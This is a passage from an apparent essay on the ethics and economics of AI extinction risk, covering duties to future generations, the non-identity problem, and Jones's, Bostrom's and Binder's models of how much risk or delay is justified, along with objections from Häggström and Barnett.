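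Preparing for pandemics is billions of times better than the best charity if we assume the larger population, but slightly worse if we assume the smaller one and leave out the benefit to people alive now. The case for these two uses of money therefore depends heavily on space settlement or digital minds, though the case for making AI safe may not. If spending $1 billion on alignment had a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction, it would save an expected 100 lives per $100 even with the smaller population. But that chance is only illustrative, and nobody knows how much safety $1 billion would buy.

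Greaves and MacAskill also need to show that people have a duty to choose the better outcome. They argue that we should take an action when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the action breaks no serious moral rule. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that when the stakes are high, other moral considerations, such as people's freedom to pursue their own projects, become insignificant.

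Critics also call it fanatical to pursue tiny chances of enormous benefits when the same money could certainly help people now. Greaves and MacAskill take this objection seriously, but reply that refusing to pursue such chances has implausible consequences too. If the risk of catastrophe is at least 1%, the objection has less force against AI safety as a whole than against a single donor whose money will almost certainly make no difference. One can also accept the weaker view that the long-term future is one key moral priority among several, which is roughly how Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism*.

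### Duties that don't depend on adding people up

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks rules for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so a trillion tiny complaints don't add up to one grave complaint. Rahul Kumar and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns have extended this approach to future people. Someone who has to live under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship could reasonably reject a rule that let earlier people risk it for modest gains. But people who never exist can't reject anything, so contractualists ask us to take care of whoever is born, not to make the population as large as possible.

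In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh bases our duties to future people on our relationship with them, comparing them to children, who are mainly the responsibility of those who brought them into existence. On this view, we owe them a decent standard of living, which we don't owe in the same way to strangers in a distant galaxy. Every generation has this duty, so the burden on each should normally be small. Lock-in is the exception, because later generations can't repair it and most of the burden falls on people alive now. The comparison with parents is less convincing for someone who has no children and no influence over AI, though it may still apply to society as a whole.

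Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, and perhaps in art and scholarship. If he is right, much of what we value depends on there being people after us. This gives us a strong reason to protect them, but it isn't clearly a duty owed to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related obligation, owed to our contemporaries and predecessors, not to wilfully destroy the valuable things they passed on or the conditions that their long-term projects need.

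### The non-identity problem

Suppose governments in 2027 must choose between a fast and a slow path to advanced AI. Any life with welfare above 0 is worth living, and a decent life requires 8. The slow path leads to an average welfare of 12 in 2100. The fast path brings new cures and wealth ten years sooner, but in the rush a few companies end up owning nearly everything, and average welfare in 2100 is 6. Governments choose the fast path. Maya is born in 2080, has a welfare of 6 and blames the governments for it.

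A defender of the fast path can say that Maya has lost nothing. Her parents met because they both lost their jobs to automation and moved to the same town. On the slow path they would have kept those jobs and never met. Even if they had met, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm, and the child would not have been Maya. Her life is worth living, and she could have had it only on the fast path. The same is true of nearly everyone else her age. If a choice is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, choosing the fast path didn't wrong any of them.

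Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous in 1984. He asked how many of us could say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Much smaller changes also affect who is born. The European Commission estimates that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist without it. Advanced AI would change, on a much larger scale, where people live and whom they meet.

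The problem doesn't apply to a child who is five in 2027, because that child exists on both paths and can be worse off on one of them. It also doesn't apply to some decisions made after Maya is born. A government that refuses to share the wealth from AI, for example, makes her worse off than she would have been under a fairer policy. The philosopher George Sher uses a similar idea to explain how people alive now can have claims that arise from old injustices. But this reasoning doesn't help Maya with damage that nobody can repair after her birth, such as a locked-in regime.

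### What can Maya complain about?

A few philosophers accept that the fast path wrongs nobody. David Boonin thinks our intuitions mislead us because, in ordinary life, people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, people who understand the difference between being badly off and being made worse off still think such choices are wrong. Boonin's view would also make the most disruptive policies the hardest to object to, since those policies change who is born more than any others do.

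Impersonal principles easily explain why it is wrong to choose the worse future, because a world where people have a welfare level of 12 is better than one where they have a level of 6, whoever lives in it. Parfit illustrated this with two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women so that their children won't have a disability, and the other advises women to delay pregnancy for two months to prevent the same disability. Only the first makes particular children better off, but Parfit thought the two programmes were equally worthwhile.

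Impersonal principles are less convincing when the number of people changes. If the fast path led to 25 billion people with a welfare of 6 each and the slow path to 10 billion with 12 each, the fast path would be better by total welfare, 150 billion to 120 billion. By the same reasoning, a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a large population with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Judging by average welfare avoids this, but it implies that a world where everyone is in agony improves if we add people whose agony is slightly milder.

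Another approach subtracts a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If that level is 5, the fast path scores 25 billion and the slow path 70 billion. But adding ten billion people living at 4 would reduce the total by 10 billion, while adding one billion people at −2 would reduce it by only 7 billion. The approach therefore implies that adding the second group would be better, even though their lives are worse than nothing and the first group's lives are worth living.

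One can instead argue that the fast path violated Maya's rights even though it didn't make her worse off. In an example discussed by James Woodward, an airline clerk refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The clerk saved Smith's life but still violated his rights. Parfit replied that someone who is glad to be alive would probably waive any right that her birth violated, just as an unconscious patient would presumably consent to life-saving surgery. But Maya can be glad to exist and still complain that she was owed a fairer start.

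An appeal to rights can also imply that too many acts are wrong. If being born into slavery violates a child's rights, an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would seem to do wrong by having a child. One response is to focus on exploitation. The enslaved couple don't gain unfairly at their child's expense, but people in 2027 who take the early benefits of AI and leave Maya with the burdens arguably do.

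Another reply relies on the threshold notion of harm. Maya lives at 6 and the standard is 8, so the fast path harmed her, even though she could not have existed above the standard. But losses above the standard don't count as harm on this view, so the fast path would have harmed nobody if it had led to 13 and the slow path to 16.

Kumar avoids comparing Maya with herself in another world. An architect owes safe stairs to whoever attends the school she designs, without knowing their names. Similarly, governments in 2027 owed proper care to whoever would be born in 2080, including, as it turned out, Maya. Floris (2026) adopts this view in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* and argues that the wrong lies in ignoring later people's claims when we act, regardless of which individuals will have those claims.

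Kumar's reply still needs a theory of how much care is proper. The reply, combined with a threshold, probably gives Maya her best complaint, because it explains both why governments owed her something and why a welfare of 6 was too little. We need an impersonal principle, despite the difficulties with population size, to explain why a welfare of 16 is better than 13 when the two outcomes contain different people who all have good lives.

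### Risks imposed without consent

Nobody born in 2080 can agree to the risks that people take now. That alone doesn't make the risks wrong, because people born later can't agree to the alternatives either. A world without advanced AI might leave them with diseases that AI could have cured. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients when it is in the patients' interest, and perhaps we can take risks for future people when it is in theirs.

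A faster transition to advanced AI would most benefit people who are ill now and investors who want early profits. People born in 2080 might get the same cures on either path, and they would suffer most of the harm if the rush produced a permanent dictatorship. A surgeon can't justify a risky operation by saying it will benefit someone other than the patient. Developers would have a better excuse for taking a risk if avoiding it also meant that later people lost the benefits.

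A reckless choice may be wrong even if, by luck, it harms no one. Floris imagines that people now alive ignore climate change for trivial benefits, although it threatens terrible harm to people two thousand years from now. A century from now, another generation solves the problem. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged the distant people, because it ignored their claims. An AI company would similarly do wrong by releasing a system that it had good reason to think it couldn't control, even if no harm followed. One can agree that the company acted wrongly, like a drunk driver who gets home safely, but doubt that it wronged people it never affected.

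We also can't forbid every risk that people haven't agreed to, since that would rule out driving and most industry. A more workable test is whether someone exposed to the risk could reasonably reject a rule that allowed it, given what she stands to gain and whether a safer path would bring most of the same benefits. The risk of extinction falls first on people who already exist, including about two billion children, who can't give informed consent either.

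### Does extinction wrong people who are never born?

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greatest difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. On a total view, he is right if those descendants would have good lives.

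On most person-affecting views, we wrong nobody by failing to create future people, because nobody has a right to be born. A couple who decide not to have children don't wrong the children they could have had. Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that a contractualist can object to extinction because existing people would suffer, die early or fall into despair. She did not think the loss of future people or of civilisation could by itself make extinction wrong. It seems to follow that if everyone freely and happily chose to have no children, nobody would be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sufficiency theory may also give us no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one.

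Many people believe that it is wrong to create miserable people but that there is no duty to create happy ones. If we considered only those duties, any risk of miserable lives would count against continuing humanity, and happy lives could never make up for it. Extinction would then look like the safest option. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find value in humanity's continuation that doesn't depend on the rights of possible people.

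Scheffler finds some of that value in the projects of people now alive. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a mechanism that could cause extinction is bad even if extinction never happens, because it undermines the security people need to live valuable lives. Her argument is a reason to object to building an uncontrollable AI system, whatever one thinks about people who will never be born.

An AI system that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion living people, which is wrong under any plausible moral theory. The theories differ more on how large a risk the living may accept in return for benefits to themselves, and on extinction without violence. If AI companions became so attractive that people gradually stopped having children, humanity could disappear over several centuries without anyone's rights being violated. A total utilitarian might still call that the greatest loss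 in history, while many contractualists would see no wrong in it.

### Leaving later people a choice

Suppose an AI government that nobody could remove would keep everyone's welfare at 16 in 2150, while people who governed themselves would reach only 14. If our only duty is to make later people well off, we should choose the AI government. But even if the 16 already accounts for any welfare people lose by not governing themselves, many would feel that the decision isn't ours to make, just as an adult can object to having a guardian she can't dismiss, even one who runs her affairs very well.

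Rawls's theory supports that complaint, because it requires us to pass on just institutions and not merely wealth. People who care only about welfare also have a good reason to preserve later people's choices. As Halsband points out, AI systems have little or no data on what future people will prefer. A system trained on our preferences might give our descendants a world that suits us but not them.

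Every generation removes some options for later ones, and some should be removed, such as the freedom to bring back slavery. A duty to preserve every option is therefore less plausible than a duty to leave later people able to make and revise their common decisions, while protecting the basic rights people need to take part. This is separate from the duty to make them well off, because a regime could fulfil either one without the other. It isn't absolute, since some permanent limits on dangerous weapons might be justified if the alternative were a high chance of extinction.

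### People in need today

Worrying about people in 2150 can seem perverse while hundreds of millions now live in extreme poverty. Floris supports this objection by arguing that people who will probably exist, whom he calls "expected persons", already have rights against us, but weaker ones than people who exist now. He reasons that expected persons matter only because actual persons matter, and that the source of a value is worth more than what derives from it. On this view, if the same resources could either protect future people from the worst effects of climate change or feed people who are hungry now, and both interests were equally weighty, we should feed the hungry. But a vital interest of future people can still outweigh a trivial interest of ours.

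His argument for weaker rights is open to doubt. Suppose someone can defuse only one of two bombs. One will kill ten children tomorrow, and the other will certainly kill eleven children in twenty years, none of them born yet. If later people's rights were even moderately weaker, they should save the ten. But if nobody else could ever defuse the second bomb, it is hard to see why the eleven should count for less. In real cases, the later harm is usually less certain and other people may have time to prevent it, which could explain much of our preference for helping people now.

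Prioritarians have another reason to put present need first. If advanced AI makes later people much richer, poor people today are among the worst off who will ever live, so benefits to them count for more. But this assumes that the transition to advanced AI goes well. Safety work matters most if the transition would otherwise go badly, and in that case later people may be worse off than anyone today.

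For AI, the conflict between present and future people is often about delay rather than money. If slower development postpones a cure by ten years, people who are ill now will die waiting for it, and their claim is as strong as anyone's. This is a serious reason not to delay longer than safety requires. But helping the world's poor is a weak reason to rush, because much of what they need already exists. Nearly five million children under five die every year, mostly from causes that doctors can already prevent or treat. Governments could save many of them whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

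In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to its Pact for the Future. States promised to safeguard the needs and interests of people who do not yet exist, to consider long-term effects when making policy, and to manage the risks of new technologies while using their benefits. These promises are broad enough to cover most of the duties discussed here, but they are not legally binding, and states that ignore them face no penalty. The declaration doesn't give future people legal rights or anyone to sue on their behalf, and it sets no limit on the risks that a government or an AI company may take. States only took note of a proposal for a special UN envoy for future generations. The General Assembly plans to review progress in the session that begins in September 2028.

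## How much risk of extinction could the benefits justify?

The UN declaration sets no limit on the risks of AI, but economists and philosophers have tried to calculate one. Their answers range from almost no risk to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most of this gap comes from differences in what they count as a benefit and whose lives they include.

### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. People choose in advance how many years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. If the system runs for T years, expected welfare is

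EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, N is the number of people, ρ is the discount rate, c₀ is today's consumption and u is the welfare a person gets from consumption. Being dead counts as zero.

Running the system for another year raises everyone's consumption by g but adds a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption and calls it v(c). His usual figure of $250,000 for a year of life, divided by American consumption of about $40,000 per person, gives a v of about 6. People should keep the system running while δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

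v(c*) = g/δ

With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10. A year of life is worth only 6 years of consumption today, so people should switch the system on. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so they would pay more for a year of life, and v rises until it reaches 10. With a yearly risk of 2%, the right-hand side is 5. This is below 6 from the start, so they should never switch the system on.

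How long they should run it at 1% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With c as consumption relative to today's, v is then 6 + ln c, and consumption has to rise almost 55-fold before v reaches 10. If γ is 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57%.

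| Risk aversion (γ) | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Someone with log utility would therefore accept a one-in-three overall chance of extinction if the yearly risk were 1%, but none if it were 2%. Jones says he made up both figures, and nobody can yet measure the real risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

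The acceptable risk also depends on how rich people are. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should start the system at any yearly risk below 4%. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13 and the limit is below 0.8%. Poor people therefore have more reason to accept the risk than rich people do, but an AI system that killed everyone would also kill those who had wanted to refuse it.

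### Why unlimited wealth may be worth little

A γ of 2 makes people cautious because it puts a ceiling on welfare. In Jones's units, welfare is then 7 − 1/c. An average American is at 6 today and could never pass 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise her welfare by at most a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. If she would otherwise stay at 6 forever, she should accept an extinction risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%, in return for infinite consumption.

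Going without AI is more attractive in Jones's second model, because consumption still grows by 2% a year. People would get much of the way from 6 to 7 anyway, so the limit falls to 7.1%. The risk comes only once, when people adopt the technology. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
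|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With log utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1. Stevenson and Wolfers' findings on life satisfaction fit log utility better, but they cover incomes that many people already have. Multiplying average American consumption by 55 would bring it to $2.2 million a year, and the last doubling before that point probably wouldn't improve a life as much as the first.

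If γ is 2 or more, growth in consumption alone can't justify the 10% chance of extinction or similar disaster that the median AI researcher gave in the latest survey.

### What longer lives change

Longer lives raise the limits so much because the ceiling on welfare doesn't restrict their value as it does the value of extra consumption. In Jones's example, AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who could gain another 100 years of life has reason to accept a considerable risk of losing the 100 she already expects. From her own point of view, only the total risk of death matters, not whether cancer or AI kills her.

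The best argument for accepting a large risk of extinction is that advanced AI could produce medicine that doubles the human lifespan. Curing a few diseases wouldn't be enough to do that, and no drug has come close. The argument also assumes that people can't get the same medicine from safer AI systems, or from the same systems after more safety work.

The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to people born later. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also mean a larger population. In his simplest illustration, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the population. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that. But if the Earth couldn't support the extra people, total welfare would rise much less, which would justify much less risk.

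### How much to spend on safety

People can also pay to reduce the risk instead of just accepting or refusing it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones estimates that society in effect spent 4% of GDP during the COVID pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

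These sums assume that money can remove the risk. To allow for the possibility that it can't, Jones derives a rule for the best share of GDP to spend, s:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the remaining risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is again measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low figures of 0.1 for effectiveness, 0.1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the rule implies spending about 1.8% of GDP.

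Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The risk of extinction without any spending to reduce it ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from none to all. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. The best level was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little, and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

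These results depend on guesses about effectiveness that have hardly any evidence behind them, and safety researchers might struggle to use 8% of GDP well. But the calculation gives no weight to future generations, so even entirely selfish people would often have good reason to spend a lot. With modest concern for future generations, the average rises to 18.4% of GDP.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom also begins with the interests of people now alive, but he reaches a much bolder result. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If advanced AI could reverse ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching such a system has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching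 it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, most of those years are too far away to count for much, and the limit falls to about 44%, while the limit for a gain to 60 years falls to about 15%.

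The calculation also treats death as the worst result, although several commenters on Bostrom's paper point out that AI could leave people in permanent servitude or torment. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the highest justifiable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

### How long should people wait?

Surgeons sometimes postpone an operation because a safer method is on its way. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk over time while people go on dying at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. Under his assumptions, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

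P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best moment comes when P is about 19%. Another year of waiting would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so losing her 81% chance of surviving the launch, which also costs about two points.

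The table gives Bostrom's best delays for different starting risks, along with the risk that remains when a delay ends.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk remaining after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
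| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderately fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless in most cases and very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch. Time preference usually lengthens the delay. Someone who faces a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should launch advanced AI immediately if she doesn't discount the future, but wait 29 years if she discounts it at 3% a year. If life after the launch would be twice as good, she should launch immediately even at that discount rate.

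The average of 40 years doesn't show the conflict between old and young. Under the formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left should launch at a risk of 54%, while someone with 75 years left should wait until it is about 11%. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

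He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one version of the model, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% a year for the next year, and then more slowly. If the system already exists and the risk is 20%, the best choice in this version is to pause for 1.3 years before launching. If the system is still five years away, the best choice is to build it quickly and then pause, launching almost four years earlier than people otherwise would.

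Much of the advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute it because they think any system weak enough to test safely can't show how a stronger one will behave. The advice also assumes that developers will pause when they get there, but a 1.3-year pause would be very expensive for a company that had raced its rivals for years.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his results support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Countries might keep developing AI in secret or move the work into their militaries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly once the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous amount of political control, and a short pause might become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but racing also has side effects that his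 model leaves out, such as secret military work and exclusive access to powerful systems.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and hardly considers what they want. Many people care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival, and few would accept a 95% chance of universal death for the chance to live a thousand years. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

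The comparison with surgery makes the lack of consent more serious, since a surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good. In the comments on his paper, Bostrom replies that a patient still needs to know the odds before deciding, and that one can study them without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of using the result to justify a launch that most people oppose. In the November poll, 58% of Americans said they would stop AI from advancing if they could.

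Another commenter on Bostrom's paper points to a footnote where x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the same formula, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The commenter adds that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse if you care at all about later generations, because the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants.

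Bostrom answered that he meant the formula to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting technology advance, and he notes that the lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. These replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a risk. The difference between killing and allowing progress is also small in an extreme case, because a developer who thought a launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone would be doing much more than letting technology advance.

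Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He lists this as a limitation and says that many people's instinct to treat the two differently could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars supports that instinct, since only extinction prevents every later generation from existing.

The surgery comparison also assumes that the patient has no other treatment. If medicine without superintelligence could extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 200, the 97% limit would fall only to 86%. But with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would grow from eight months to more than 15 years, because far fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but some commenters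 complain that he doesn't estimate how likely one is. The slow progress of drug trials suggests that nobody should count on a breakthrough, though existing AI systems might help.

### What future generations add

In Jones's first model, the acceptable risk of extinction doesn't depend on the number of people or the weight given to future generations. Both multiply the benefit of growth and the loss from extinction equally, so they cancel out. This happens because people have only one chance to get the growth. Refusing the gamble leaves every later generation poorer, while losing it means none will exist.

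If people could take the same step later, refusing it now would only postpone the benefit. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be worthwhile on an impersonal view if it reduces existential risk. Suppose humanity could last a million years and a ten-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The delay gives up 0.001% of that future, while the added safety is worth 1% of it, a thousand times as much. If humanity could last a billion years, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of up to ten million years, provided that nothing else destroyed humanity in the meantime.

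The same ten-year wait would affect people now alive very differently, because about 22% of them would die during it at a death rate of 1 in 40 a year. If the wait reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, their life expectancy on Bostrom's assumptions would drop from 1,260 years to about 1,000. They would each give up around 260 years of life expectancy for the benefit of people who don't yet exist.

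Even on an impersonal view, other dangers limit how long people should wait to launch AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. In the model, people should launch when another year of safety work would improve the odds of surviving the launch by no more than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year and AI would remove them, people should wait about 29 years, compared with eight months when only existing people count. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the wait is about eight years.

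Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish people would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. For example, a technique that reduced the risk from 60% to 30% might persuade a developer to launch a system it otherwise wouldn't have.

In Jones's second model, if AI speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give more weight to the future, even if the reward is infinite consumption. This is because growth at 2% a year would eventually bring later generations close to the ceiling on welfare without taking the risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises as people give more weight to the future, reaching about 91% when they discount it very little, because people in the model can never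 get the longer lives any other way. In practice they could probably wait and try again, so long as no catastrophe or permanent ban prevented it.

Even modest concern for future generations can justify delaying AI long enough to remove most of the risk that selfish people would accept. One commenter on Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, selfish people would wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19%. People willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy could wait almost twenty years and launch at about 6%.

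### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett thinks the living would have to sacrifice far too much under the longtermist argument for delay. He co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so he has a commercial interest in faster progress. In comments on Bostrom's paper, he argues that it is wrong to treat the interests of billions of real people as negligible because of speculation about what might happen in millions of years. If each possible future person counts significantly, more than 10²³ of them will outweigh any benefit to the living. He calls this a ghastly moral position and says he would reject it even if the risks of moving fast were higher than he thinks.

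Barnett also argues that forcing companies to pause would actively harm patients. If someone stopped an operation at gunpoint, we would blame them for the patient's death, and he sees a government that blocks medical progress the same way. Another commenter replies that a sick person has no right to a discovery nobody has made yet, and that we don't blame a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Barnett answers that a scientist who retires chooses not to help, whereas a pause stops people who want to help.

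He is right that a delay would have victims as real as those of an accident. Advocates of a pause should say how many deaths they would accept for how much safety. But governments regularly stop companies from selling untested medicines that might work, because they might also kill people, and few of us would compare every drug regulator to a gunman. The comparison with the surgeon also leaves out the danger to everyone else. If the operation had a 10% chance of killing all the other patients in the hospital, stopping it could be justified even though the patient on the table would die.

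Even if we reject longtermism, developing AI quickly isn't necessarily the right choice for people alive today. Jones puts the highest acceptable risk of extinction at 2% to 5% if AI speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives, and those limits don't depend on any special concern for the distant future. Häggström's demand for consent is based on the wishes of people alive today.

Barnett admits that his case for moving fast depends largely on the risk from AI being low. If that risk were 0.5%, Binder's rule would also favor launching at once, given the same 10% yearly progress and a 0.1% risk from other dangers, so Barnett and the longtermists would have little to disagree about. If the risk from AI were 10%, Binder's rule would favor waiting about 22 years. Bostrom's formula would still favor launching immediately, because it gives no weight to anyone born later.

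## Does confidence change the risks that developers and governments accept?

Barnett favours speed partly because he thinks the risk is low. He may be right, but nobody can yet measure the risk, so developers and governments can act only on their perception of it. If hope leads them to underestimate the danger, they may accept risks they would refuse if they knew the odds.

Unconditional confidence is the belief that things will go well whatever anyone does, while conditional confidence is the belief that they can go well if people do the right things. The economist Paul Romer, in *Conditional Optimism*, compares the first to a child waiting for presents and the second to a child planning a treehouse, who still needs wood, nails and friends to help. Cautious hope about advanced AI is conditional confidence, the belief that a good outcome is a realistic prospect if people handle the risks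 well.

Most AI executives who talk about risk express conditional confidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can make the risks very small if they choose well.

### How errors about risk change decisions

Suppose a developer gains B if a new system works and loses L if it causes a disaster. If the probability of disaster is p, launching is worth (1 − p)B − pL, which is above zero as long as

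p < B/(B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 9, she should launch only if the risk is below 10%. If she underestimates the risk by half, she will launch at any true risk up to 20%. At 20%, the launch is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the expected loss is as large as the gain from a successful launch. If she instead estimates twice the true risk, she will refuse launches worth making, those with a true risk between 5% and 10%. The most she could give up that way is an expected gain of 0.5, half the largest expected loss from underestimating the risk.

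But reckless behaviour doesn't prove overconfidence. A company that expects to bear only a ninth of the damage has an L of 1, so it would launch at any risk below 50% even if it knew the risk exactly.

Conditional confidence can improve the decision. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and safety work that lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2 would cut it to 5%. An unconditionally confident developer, who puts the risk at 1% whatever she does, would skip the work because by her estimate it could gain her at most 0.1. A fatalist, who believes nothing can reduce the 20%, would also skip it. A conditionally confident developer, who believes the work reduces the risk, would do the work, launch, and come out 0.3 ahead.

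She comes out ahead only because the work is as effective as she thinks. If it cut the risk to 12% instead of 5%, she would lose 0.4 on average while believing she had been careful. The blogger Zvi raises this kind of problem in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. The complaint is fair because a condition restrains a developer only if she can recognise when she has failed to meet it.

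### When the most optimistic developer decides

Several companies and governments may soon be able to build dangerous AI systems, and a single launch could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is a problem even if all these companies and governments want what is best for everyone. When each can act alone, the one most optimistic about the outcome decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin imported some because he thought a few could do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

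In the model, an action has a true value V*, and each of N actors estimates it with a random error. Each goes ahead if her own estimate is above zero. If the true value is below zero, the probability that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With five independent actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Their estimates are right on average, but the average doesn't decide anything.

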